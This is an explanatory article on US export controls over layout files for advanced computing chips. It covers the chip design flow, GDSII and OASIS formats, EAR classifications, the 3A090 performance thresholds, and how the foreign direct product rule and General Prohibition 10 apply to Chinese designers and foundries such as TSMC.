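# US export controls on chip layout files and the role of American chip-design software

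## How a chip layout file reaches a foundry, and how US export law works

A chip layout file is the drawing a factory uses to make a chip. It gives the outline of every shape on every layer, usually in the GDSII format, and sending it to the factory is the designer's last step before manufacturing. Since October 2022, a designer headquartered in China has needed a US license to send such a file abroad if the chip is an advanced computing chip, the kind used to train and run large AI models. The factory is often in Taiwan, and neither company has to be American. The United States claims jurisdiction because the designer made the file with American software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

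### Who designs and who manufactures

Intel and Samsung both design and make chips. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm are fabless, meaning they design chips but own no chip factories. They hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. A foundry produces wafers, discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a chip. A packaging company, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company, then cuts up the wafer, mounts each chip in a protective case with electrical contacts, and tests it. US regulations also use the term OSAT, but they call a foundry a "front-end fabricator".

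The layout file crosses borders because of this division of labor. A company that designed and made its chips on one site would not need to send the file to anyone.

### From specification to tape-out

Until the 1970s, engineers sketched circuits by hand. Today, a fabless company in Shanghai that wants to sell an AI processor would use electronic design automation (EDA) software at nearly every step of the design. US regulations call part of this software electronic computer-aided design (ECAD).

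Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Architects then divide the chip into blocks, such as computing cores, memory and links to other chips, and decide which to license ready-made from firms such as Arm. The industry calls these ready-made blocks core IP.

The next step is logic design, in which engineers describe the behavior of each block in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. The text looks like computer code, but it describes which values move into which registers at each tick of the circuit's clock. Simulation programs run the description against test cases to predict what the circuit would do. Engineers want to find their mistakes at this stage, when they can fix them by editing text, because fixing a mistake after manufacture can mean paying for the chip to be made again.

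A synthesis program translates the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, which are small circuits already drawn for a particular factory process.

The chip first gets a physical layout when placement software gives every cell a position on the silicon and routing software draws several stacked levels of metal wires to join the cells. Nobody could do this by hand for a chip with billions of transistors.

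Then the engineers check the result. Equivalence checking confirms that the gates still do what the original description required, and timing analysis confirms that signals arrive soon enough. A design rule check compares every width and gap with the minimum that the factory can print. A layout-versus-schematic check derives a circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the intended one. *Is it time to switch to OASIS.MASK?*, by Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault of the French layout software maker Xyalis, reports that different programs fill in certain awkward shapes differently, such as a wire with a segment shorter than its own width. A layout can therefore pass the design rule and layout-versus-schematic checks and still be manufactured incorrectly.

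After the checks, the company sends the finished layout to the foundry. Engineers call this handover the tape-out, because the file once traveled on magnetic tape.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Reinsch and Junusova (2025) count more than 40 steps in the full design flow. A large design can occupy hundreds of engineers for several years. They cite a projected cost of $725 million for a chip of the 2-nanometer generation. Only a few vendors sell software for the whole flow. The main three are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a US-based subsidiary of the German company Siemens. Together they hold most of the world market.

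To target a factory, all of this software needs data from the foundry, which supplies it as a process design kit (PDK). UC San Diego's *Process Design Kit (PDK) Guidance* describes a PDK as a set of files that model a fabrication process for the design tools. A typical kit holds a library of basic devices, their electrical parameters and the rules for the final checks. Most kits are confidential. Michigan State University's *Process Design Kit (PDK)*, a compliance page for its researchers, lists TSMC, Samsung, Intel and GlobalFoundries among the companies that license kits to the university, typically under a non-disclosure agreement.

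EDA vendors work with the foundries to build each new kit into their programs, often well before the process is ready for customers. A layout made with one foundry's kit is of little use at another, because cells, wire spacings and device models differ between processes. A designer who switches foundries can keep the Verilog but must repeat most of the work from synthesis onward.

### What a GDSII file contains

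Calma, an early maker of layout systems, introduced GDSII in 1978. The format is simple enough that SPIE's *GDSII Stream Format*, a handbook appendix that reprints parts of the 1987 manual, describes all of its record types in a few pages.

The basic element is the polygon. Each polygon has a layer number and a list of corner coordinates, which are whole numbers of nanometers by default. The list must end with the same corner it started with, so a rectangle takes five coordinate pairs.

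Cells contain polygons and can also contain other cells, which keeps the file manageable. A chip may have millions or billions of transistors, but it usually has only a few transistor configurations, according to COMSOL's *The GDS-II File Format*. The file has to define each configuration only once, then record where the copies go and any rotation or mirroring. A single array entry can place a grid of up to 32,767 columns by 32,767 rows, or more than a billion copies.

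Layers generally correspond to steps in manufacturing. One layer might outline the areas where transistors will sit, another the first level of metal wire, and another the small vertical contacts that connect levels.

The file lacks information that matters for export control. The manual defines record types for polygons, paths, references to cells, text labels and short free-form properties, but none for what the circuit computes, how fast it runs, who ordered it or where the finished chips will go. A designer may hint at such things in a label but doesn't have to. The designer keeps the Verilog, and the foundry keeps the recipe for the process (temperatures, gases, exposure times). Software can recover transistors and wires from the shapes, as the layout-versus-schematic check does on every design. Working out the product's purpose from a few billion transistors is much harder, and a foundry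 that wants to know it will normally have to ask.

### From file to wafer

The foundry or a specialist mask shop first converts the drawing into mask data. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one exposure. The designer's layers do not match the mask layers one to one, according to Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault. The conversion produces some mask layers by combining drawn layers with operations such as AND and NOT, and it omits layers drawn only to help software recognize a device. A machine then writes each pattern onto its plate, commonly with an electron beam.

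The factory uses light to project a mask's pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. It then etches material away according to the pattern, deposits new material, and repeats the cycle with the next mask until the circuit is complete.

GDSII is an old format, and full-chip files now run to hundreds of gigabytes or even terabytes, according to Siemens' *Stop waiting for GDSII layouts to finish loading*. The industry's replacement is OASIS, the Open Artwork System Interchange Standard, which the trade association SEMI first published in March 2004; the current revision is SEMI's *Specification for OASIS* (2016). OASIS stores the same kind of information in less space. For example, it can record a square as one corner and a size, while GDSII lists every corner. *OASIS vs. GDSII stream format efficiency* (Reich and Nakagawa, 2003) cites earlier papers that found OASIS files to be 5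 to 20 times smaller. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, says every major foundry accepts OASIS. People in the industry still call the final layout "GDSII" whichever format it is in.

### The vocabulary of US export law

BIS controls exports of commercial and dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations reach only things that are "subject to the EAR", a phrase that marks the limit of the agency's jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* puts four main groups inside that limit:

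- everything physically in the United States;
- everything of US origin, wherever it now is;
- foreign-made items that contain more than a set share of controlled US content;
- certain foreign-made items that someone produced with particular US technology or software, under what lawyers call the foreign direct product rule.

A Chinese layout file comes in through the last of these.

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

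Exporters classify an item by finding it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components. The other letters are B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99 and usually needs no license. In October 2022, BIS created 3A090 for high-performance chips and put controls on the related technology under 3E001, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

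The regulations classify a layout file as technology (letter E) and the program that made it as software (letter D). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. It defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, in any form. Its examples of technology include "computer-aided design files", and its examples of development include "layouts". A GDSII file is technology because it holds coordinates and no instructions. An OASIS file is too, because the definition does not depend on the format.

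The stages of the Shanghai company's project therefore fall under different entries. The software example in the table comes from a June 2026 briefing by the ESD Alliance (2026), the design-software industry's trade group, and the codes for PDKs come from UC San Diego.

| Item | Kind | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| ECAD program specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type | Software | 3D006 |
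| PDK | Technology | 3E001, 3E991 or EAR99, depending on the process |
| Layout file of an advanced computing chip | Technology | 3E001 |
| The finished advanced computing chip | Commodity | 3A090 |

Each entry has its own license rules, so a company can lawfully hold design software and still need a license for a file it makes with that software.

The regulations also distinguish three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export goes from one foreign country to another, so sending a layout file from Shanghai to a foundry in Taiwan is a re-export if the file is subject to the EAR. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, as when a Chinese company passes a controlled file to another Chinese company. Routing an item through a third country does not avoid the controls, because BIS applies the rules for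 the final destination.

The definitions of export and re-export both cover "transmission" and add "in any manner", so uploading a layout file to a foundry's server counts just as a physical shipment does. Michigan State University tells its staff to treat the electronic transfer of a tape-out to a foreign foundry as an export and to have the file classified first.

BIS does not count sending unclassified technology as an export or re-export if strong encryption protects it from end to end and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). But a foundry needs the decryption key to make masks from an encrypted layout file, and anyone who provides the key knowing that this will release controlled technology needs authorization comparable to that for the technology itself.

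Knowledge here includes awareness that something is highly likely. BIS may infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts, so a company can't protect itself by deliberately not asking questions.

Some license requirements depend on the recipient. The Entity List names organizations, including Huawei, to which exports require a license even when the same item could go to others in the same country without one. The scope varies by entry, and for many it covers everything subject to the EAR, even EAR99 items.

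A license is a specific permission from BIS, while a license exception is a standing permission that an exporter may use without applying if the transaction meets its conditions. When a company must apply, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy the regulations set for that license requirement. Under a presumption of denial, the default is refusal, and the applicant has to give officials a reason to depart from it. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default and weigh the item, the recipient and the risk of diversion (delivery to a user or for a use other than the declared one). Other departments, including State, Defense and Energy, take part in the process. If BIS intends to refuse, it sends the applicant a letter with its reasons, and the refusal takes effect 45 days later unless the applicant persuades the agency otherwise.

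## The license requirement for layout files sent from China

The October 2022 rule fills thirty pages of the Federal Register, and most of them concern finished chips and factory equipment. The requirement for layout files is now a single long sentence in § 742.6 of the EAR, the section on controls for regional stability. The explanation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) amounts to five conditions. The sender needs a license if all five are true:

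- the technology is leaving China, for any destination in the world;
- it is technology for designing, developing or producing an advanced computing chip (3E001 for 3A090, in the codes of the control list);
- a company headquartered in China developed it;
- it is the "direct product" of certain software subject to the EAR;
- it is for producing advanced computing chips, or computers and assemblies that contain them.

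A GDSII file for an AI processor, drawn in Shanghai with a Synopsys or Cadence program, meets all the conditions. The software condition gives the United States jurisdiction over the file. The companion provision on jurisdiction, § 734.9(h), covers technology that a Chinese company developed for producing a mask, a wafer or a die, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 text. A layout file fits that definition, but a Verilog description of the same processor is a harder case because it is still several steps away from a mask.

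The license requirement does not depend on the chip's purpose or buyer. A company that designs a fast enough processor needs the license whether the processor is for hospital scanners or a missile program.

BIS justified the requirement by citing the "historical precedent of chips designed by PRC entities being diverted" to support China's military modernization, and an inherent risk that the same would happen with advanced computing chips. It named no chip or company in that explanation, but elsewhere in the rule it notes that in April 2021 it put seven Chinese organizations on the Entity List for supporting military modernization, military actors or weapons programs. One of the seven was Phytium, a processor designer in Tianjin.

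The requirement includes no test of purpose, for a reason given in the same document. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian research and industry to the defense sector, makes it hard to tell which items are for military use. Layout files make this harder still because the format has no field for the customer. BIS therefore based the requirement on performance, which an engineer can calculate. The requirement covers files sent anywhere in the world, so it also applies to chips that the designer promises to sell only outside China.

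This control is unilateral. BIS said it would replace the control with a multilateral one if an international export control regime adopted controls on the same technology.

The license requirement has one general exclusion, in § 742.6, for "deemed" exports and re-exports of this technology. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as a deemed export to that person's country. A Chinese engineer at a Taiwanese foundry can therefore work on a properly licensed file without a second license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) adds that nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria still need one, because separate anti-terrorism controls apply to them.

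### Which chips count as advanced

The control list defines an advanced computing chip with two numbers.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Multiplying by bit length keeps a designer from improving the score by quoting the chip's speed at a different bit length. For example, a chip that does 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second can often do about 100 trillion 16-bit ones, and both give a TPP of 1,600.

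Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Only dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count toward the area.

The thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
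| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A note to the entry removes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, provided their TPP is below 4,800. (A later paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.)

The faster of two designs from the Shanghai company does 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 320 × 16 = 5,120. That is above 4,800, which puts the chip in 3A090.a. Its size and market make no difference, so it would be in 3A090.a even if the company sold it as a graphics card for gamers.

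The slower chip does 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a die of 250 mm². Its TPP is 200 × 8 = 1,600, a third of the main threshold, but its performance density is 1,600 ÷ 250 = 6.4, which is above 5.92. This chip is therefore in 3A090.a too if the company designed or marketed it for data centers. If not, the note excludes it from all of 3A090.

BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by buying more, smaller chips. Three of the slower chips add up to a TPP of 4,800.

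The slower chip also only just falls within the entry. At 199 trillion operations a second, its TPP would be 1,592 and it would fall outside. The designer could instead spread the same circuits over more silicon. Above about 270 mm², the density drops below 5.92 and the chip moves to 3A090.b. Above 500 mm², it drops below 3.2 and the chip leaves 3A090. However, the extra silicon makes every chip more expensive to produce.

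The October 2022 version of the entry covered chips that met both a processing threshold of 4,800 and a minimum rate of data transfer with neighboring chips. BIS then learned that chips outside those limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips inside them. The 2023 version has no transfer rate, so a designer can no longer avoid the control by slowing the connections between chips.

### What has changed since October 2022

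The first change extended the controls to Macau from January 17, 2023. BIS already treated Hong Kong as part of China for these controls. According to *Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Expanded*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the agency was concerned that Macau's position as a special administrative region of China could make it a route for diversion.

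The October 2023 revision extended the requirement from designers headquartered in China to any designer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS had seen credible reports of Chinese companies using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. Under the parent test, a Chinese group cannot avoid the requirement simply by registering its design subsidiary elsewhere.

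Section 742.6 is also unclear about whether a layout file sent from China to Taiwan needs a license. The June 2026 version, in the eCFR's *Regional stability* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers files sent from a D:5 country to anywhere in the world, but the same sentence excludes "any destination also specified in" groups A:5 and A:6. Those groups contain US allies and partners, including South Korea in A:5 and Taiwan in A:6. The exclusion could therefore exempt a file sent from Shanghai to TSMC, which is close to the central case BIS had in mind. It could instead limit which countries of origin are covered. The word "also" favors this second reading, since it suggests a place already on the D:5 list.

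The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 text of § 744.23 separately requires a license for the same kind of file when it moves "from or within" a listed country "to any destination worldwide". In that section, the exclusion clearly applies to the place the file comes from. Under that text, the Shanghai company needs a license to send its file to Taiwan however one reads § 742.6.

Both provisions depend on where the file is sent from as well as who developed it. If a Chinese group's design office in Singapore sends a file straight to Taiwan, neither provision's wording covers the transfer. But the file is still subject to the EAR, and sending the finished chips to any company in the group would still require a license.

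In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the most powerful chips and their technology to any country. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to a post on LexBlog, a site that carries law firms' articles, this confused exporters because the Diffusion Rule had moved an older license requirement from § 744.23 into § 742.6. That requirement covered chips sent anywhere to companies headquartered in China, and it was unclear whether BIS had suspended it as well.

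Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance that the license requirement for advanced chips still applies to those entities. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the agency's promise not to enforce that rule did not affect the requirement. The requirement for layout files is older still, so the same reasoning would keep it in force.

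The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, ended the detour. It formally rescinds the worldwide license requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists two things that BIS kept:

- the worldwide reach of § 734.9(h), under which a foreign-made advanced chip or its design technology can be subject to the EAR wherever it is going;
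- License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, for companies that make these chips.

Keeping the worldwide reach changes little for Chinese designers, because the 2024 text of § 734.9(h) already covered technology they developed for making a mask, wafer or die, whatever its destination. Neither BIS's summary of the new rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview lists the requirement for Chinese layout files among the provisions removed. Chinese designers are probably affected more by the change to foundry checks, which leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is a controlled data-center chip.

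### The chance of getting a license

In 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for most license applications under the new control. The exception was for manufacturing equipment going to factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries, so it does not help Chinese chip designers.

The present policy is less direct. Section 742.6 refers officials to the standards in § 744.23, which start from a presumption of denial for any entity headquartered in a D:5 country. They also contain a presumption of approval for "end users" headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country. TSMC is headquartered in one of these countries, and in one sense it is the user of a layout file, because it makes masks from it. A lawyer for the Shanghai company could argue that the presumption of approval therefore applies. The argument looks weak, because BIS imposed the requirement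 over where the chips end up, and the foundry doesn't keep them.

The rules are now looser for some finished American chips than for Chinese designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allows case-by-case review of exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the applicant supplies extra information. But the policy covers "exports of commodities", and a layout file is technology. A US exporter can therefore apply to sell China a chip with four times the TPP of the Shanghai company's faster design without facing a presumption against the application, while the Shanghai company gets no such review when it applies to send its own file abroad.

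The same mismatch exists for the less powerful chips covered by 3A090.b. In 2023 BIS created a license exception that lets a seller ship these chips to China after notifying the agency and waiting up to 25 days for an objection. The exception covers chips, computers and some software, but not 3E001 technology, and § 744.23 allows no license exception for these layout files. A Chinese company could therefore buy a 3A090.b chip from abroad after the seller notifies BIS, but would need a full license to have its own 3A090.b design made there.

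This makes some sense if the aim is to keep China buying American chips while slowing the growth of its own chip designers. It makes less sense if the aim is only to limit the Chinese military's computing power, since a finished chip provides that power sooner than a layout file does.

Outsiders cannot easily check how many licenses BIS has granted for layout files. The agency told commenters in 2023 that a statute requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless releasing it is in the national interest.

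### How General Prohibition 10 binds the foundry

A license requirement on a company in Shanghai would be hard to enforce if it bound only that company. The designer may have no staff or property in the United States, and a file leaves no record at a port. General Prohibition 10, in part 736 of the EAR, gives the requirement force by binding others as well. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, transport, finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur.

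Once a layout file has left China without the required license, no person may take "any further action" with it, as BIS explained in 2022. The foundry may not convert the file into mask data or send it to a mask shop. Strictly, it may not even keep the file on its server, and a company that discovers it has such a file should ask BIS for permission before doing anything with it.

BIS advised companies outside China to "consider confirming" that the sender had obtained a license, though the rule itself is strict. The EAR defines knowledge broadly, and a foundry knows a lot about its customers. It knows where the customer is headquartered from the contract, and which design programs the customer could have used because it supplied the PDK. It can ask for the chip's operations per second and measure the area of the die. It lacks only confirmation that the license exists, and it can ask the customer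 for a copy.

BIS also suggested that the parties obtain proof of the chip's final use and published a model certificate for suppliers to sign. The certificate is optional, and the agency does not regard it as enough on its own.

General Prohibition 10 does not apply to a foundry that honestly and reasonably believes a chip is below the 3A090 thresholds, because the foundry lacks the knowledge the prohibition requires. The designer supplies the TPP figures, so a dishonest designer has a reason to understate them. BIS later wrote separate presumptions for foundries to address this problem.

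### Files that never leave China

The cases so far involve files that cross a border. Chinese designers can also use a domestic foundry, such as SMIC, the country's largest. Does a file sent from an office in Shenzhen to a factory in Shanghai need a US license?

BIS's position is that the license requirement applies to layout files sent from China. The clearest sign is its May 13, 2025 guidance on applying General Prohibition 10 to Chinese chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds, such as Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that such chips were likely designed with US software, made with equipment based on US technology, or both, so someone had probably needed a license and not obtained one.

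In the guidance, BIS tells anyone who plans to buy, use or otherwise deal with such a chip to first confirm with the supplier that the designer had authorization to transfer the production technology to the fabricator, and that the fabricator had authorization to send the finished chip to the designer or another supplier. BIS made an allowance for companies that acquire a chip only to analyze it, for instance by taking it apart.

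The confirmation about the designer and the fabricator would be pointless for a chip made in China unless BIS thought the domestic transfer needed a license. The regulations support that view, since the 2022 rule covered transfers of the listed items "to or within" China, and § 744.23 applies to layout files that move within a D:5 country as well as to those that leave it. BIS did not create a new requirement in the guidance, but it told people outside China that they could break US law because of a transfer entirely within China.

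BIS also interprets "domestic transfer" broadly. In 2023, a commenter argued that sending an item to a repair shop should not count as one. The agency replied that it does, and that even giving an item to another company for storage changes its use and user. The agency was answering a question about hardware, but by the same logic, a designer makes a transfer when it gives its controlled layout to an outside contractor in the same country for a final check.

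BIS would probably struggle to enforce any of this inside China. A designer and a foundry that both operate there have little reason to apply for a license they expect to be refused. The guidance puts pressure on people further along the chain, such as a cloud company in Malaysia considering buying Ascend servers, the bank that would finance the purchase, or the engineer who would maintain the servers. Such a buyer will rarely be able to get the confirmation that BIS recommends, because the license probably does not exist, so the guidance works mainly as a warning not to buy.

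### One file from Shanghai to Taiwan

The Shanghai company has finished the layout of its faster chip, with a TPP of 5,120, and wants TSMC to make it.

The company's engineers need no license to create the layout file, though the design software has its own controls. The file becomes subject to the EAR when the engineers produce it with listed US software, and it is 3E001 technology because the chip is in 3A090.a. The company can pass the file between its own engineers in Shanghai, since neither the user nor the use changes. Sending it to an independent design-services firm in Beijing is an in-country transfer and requires a license.

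Uploading the layout file to TSMC is the step the 2022 requirement covers. The Shanghai company needs the license because it is sending the file out of China. It would still need the license if it encrypted the upload or sent the file through a middleman in Macau or Hong Kong.

**Making the masks and wafers.** TSMC does not apply for the designer's license. If the license exists and covers the transaction, TSMC can proceed under the license's conditions. If there is no license and TSMC knows or has good reason to suspect this, General Prohibition 10 bars it from using the file. The same rule applies to a mask shop that TSMC hires to etch the pattern onto the plate. Even if the shop has never dealt with the designer, it may not work on a file that it knows left China unlawfully.

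TSMC sends the wafers to an OSAT company elsewhere in Taiwan for packaging. The wafers now carry 3A090.a chips, which are themselves subject to the EAR. Like TSMC, the OSAT company has reason to care whether the file had the required license, because a missing license could affect the legal status of the chips made from it.

Whoever ships the finished chips to Shanghai needs a separate license, because a license to send the layout file to Taiwan doesn't cover sending processors to China. A shipment to the Shanghai company's data center in another country also needs a license, because BIS looks at where the customer has its headquarters.

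If the chips reach a buyer in a third country, that buyer is in the position described in the May 2025 guidance and should ask whether both the file and the chips moved with authorization. A missing license for the upload can therefore cause trouble for a company that bought the chips a year later and never saw the file.

The license requirement would also apply to the slower chip's layout file if the company designed the chip for data centers. If the company designed it for cars and markets it only for cars, the chip falls outside 3A090, and this license requirement does not apply to its layout file. The company would still have to satisfy the foundry, TSMC, that the description is true, and the file would contain the same kind of polygons in either case.

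### The same file from an American designer

An American company that sends TSMC a layout with the same TPP is also sending 3E001 technology for a 3A090.a chip. Its file is subject to the EAR more directly because it is of US origin, but the company does not need a license under the advanced computing controls to send it to Taiwan.

The requirement for layout files sent from China does not apply, because the developer and its parent are American and the file is not sent from a D:5 country. Since 2023, the requirements based on destination have covered countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, which leaves out Taiwan. For a time the Diffusion Rule required a license for Taiwan too, unless the manufacturing exception applied, but BIS stopped enforcing that requirement in May 2025 and has now removed it.

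TSMC does not need a license under these controls to make the American company's chips and ship them to a server builder in Taiwan or a data center in the United States. It needs one if the chips are going to China, another listed destination, or a Chinese-headquartered customer anywhere.

The American company has less freedom if it uses a foundry in Singapore. The November 2026 rule added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which exports need a license, because of the risk of diversion there. Morrison Foerster notes that the change covers related technology as well as chips. The designer would have to find out whether the manufacturing exception covers the transfer, or whether the foundry has an American parent and the sender can meet the reporting conditions.

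## Why US design software brings foreign designs under US law

A layout file that a Chinese company draws in Shanghai may contain nothing American and may never pass through the United States. Its only American connection may be the software the engineers used. BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction based on that connection.

The name "foreign direct product rule" covers a family of rules, set out in eleven paragraphs of § 734.9 in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (part 734, April 2026 text). Iran, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment each have their own paragraph. BIS aims each rule at a specific combination of items, destinations, users or uses, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

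### A test with two parts

Each version applies only to items that fall within both its product scope and its destination or end-user scope. The product scope covers certain kinds of foreign-made items made with certain American software or technology. The destination or end-user scope concerns where the item is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it.

An item that meets both parts is subject to the EAR but may not need a license. Suppose a South Korean company designs a 3A090 chip with Cadence software and sends the layout to a foundry in Taiwan. The file is subject to the EAR under the current text, but the advanced computing controls do not require a license for the transfer.

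### The advanced computing version, clause by clause

Paragraph (h) of § 734.9 is the version for advanced computing chips and their designs. BIS added it in October 2022.

To fall within the product scope, a foreign-made item must be the "direct product" of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of 27 codes on the control list. The EAR define a direct product as the immediate product of using the technology or software. The codes come from the categories for electronics, computers, and telecommunications and encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 text had 19 codes, and the eight added since are all in electronics. Two of them cover design programs that the ESD Alliance describes. 3D992 covers programs for packaging several chips together, and 3D993 includes programs for splitting one layer of a chip across several masks.

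The output must also be a 3A090 chip, a computer or assembly that contains one, or the technology for either. The clause also includes chips and computers that have their own entries on the control list but perform at the same level. A layout file for an advanced computing chip qualifies because it is 3E001 technology for 3A090, but a layout file for a slow chip doesn't, whatever software the engineers used.

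The destination scope has two alternatives. Someone must know that the item is:

- going to any location worldwide, directly or inside a larger product; or
- technology that a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with its ultimate parent there, developed for producing a mask, a wafer or a die.

The first alternative now covers files sent to any destination, which makes the second almost redundant. The 2024 version of the first alternative was narrower. It covered only items going to certain groups of countries, which excluded allies, or to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. A file going from Shanghai to TSMC fit neither description, so BIS needed the second alternative to cover it. BIS would need the second alternative again if it narrowed the first.

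### Software and factories

An item can fall within paragraph (h)'s product scope in two ways. The first is the one above, in which the item is the direct product of listed software or technology. In the second, the item comes from a plant outside the United States, and either the plant or a "major component" of it is itself the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment. The equipment can be built anywhere, so a Dutch or Japanese machine counts if it is the direct product of listed US-origin technology.

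A finished chip can fall under US law on two grounds. The foundry makes it with machines that often derive from American technology, and from a layout file that is itself technology on the US export control list.

Only the first route fits a layout file, because no factory has been involved yet, though the text leaves some room to argue otherwise. Paragraph (h) includes 3E001 technology among the outputs of a plant, and a separate paragraph in the April 2026 text treats advanced chips and computers as the "plant" that produced AI model weights, which are also just a file. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could similarly argue that a room full of servers running design software is a plant. But it would gain little, since the license requirement for layout files, as BIS described it in 2022, applies only to the direct product of certain software.

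### From Huawei to every Chinese designer

The older general version of the rule, now paragraph (b), would not have covered the new 3A090 chips, because it applies only to items under national security controls and BIS put these chips under regional stability controls. Paragraph (b) is also limited to items made with US technology or software for which the recipient must give a written assurance.

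BIS modeled paragraph (h) on a rule it had written for one company, Huawei. Huawei had been on the Entity List since May 2019, but the listing only stopped shipments of items subject to the EAR. Its subsidiary HiSilicon could still design a chip in China with American software and have TSMC make it in Taiwan, largely outside US jurisdiction.

In May 2020 BIS extended its jurisdiction to semiconductor designs that Huawei and its listed affiliates produced with certain US software or technology. It also extended its jurisdiction to chips that a foreign factory made from those designs with certain US equipment. Designs and chips were therefore covered separately, as they are in paragraph (h).

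The May rule still let Huawei buy chips that others had designed. BIS closed that gap in August 2020 by dropping the condition that the design be Huawei's. Since then, a foreign-made item has met the rule's Huawei condition if it will go into something Huawei makes or orders, or if Huawei is a party to the transaction. Nagpal notes in *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)* that Huawei can trigger the rule just by being a purchaser or an intermediate recipient. Footnote 1 on the Entity List marks the companies to which this version applies.

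At the time, the rules were scattered across the EAR, with some under General Prohibition 3 and the Huawei version in the footnote. In February 2022, a notice moved them all to § 734.9 (Federal Register, 2022).

In October 2022 BIS used the Huawei model twice. It added a new footnote 4, with almost the same test as Huawei's, to the existing Entity List entries of 28 Chinese organizations. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* calls this the "playbook initially constructed for Huawei". BIS also wrote paragraph (h), which applies the May 2020 approach to every designer headquartered in China, but only for advanced computing chips.

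Footnotes 1 and 4 have no performance threshold, so they can cover even simple chips. The processor designer Phytium is one of the 28 listed entities. If it designs a washing-machine controller with Cadence software, the layout file is subject to the EAR. The same file from an unlisted Chinese company is outside paragraph (h), because the chip's performance is far below the 3A090 threshold.

Footnote 5, from December 2024, applies only to commodities, specifically foreign-made chipmaking equipment for certain listed companies, so it does not cover layout files. By April 2026 it also covered equipment for unlisted factories in China that make advanced logic or memory chips. Its test reaches further than the others, since a machine can qualify because it contains a single chip from a plant with US-derived equipment. Footnote 5 therefore affects a Chinese designer indirectly, by limiting the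 machines that a Chinese foundry can buy to make the design.

### Why counting American content would not work

BIS has another way to claim jurisdiction over foreign products, the de minimis rule, which counts American content by value:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

A foreign-made item is generally subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if controlled US-origin content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if the item is going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria.

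The share is zero for the Shanghai company's layout file, which contains no American program because the engineers send the foundry a list of coordinates and keep the software. The share is also zero for the chip. Under BIS's guidelines for the calculation, technology and source code for designing or producing a foreign-made commodity are not "incorporated" in it. The calculation also leaves out anything that could go to the destination without a license, and ordinary design software doesn't need one for Taiwan.

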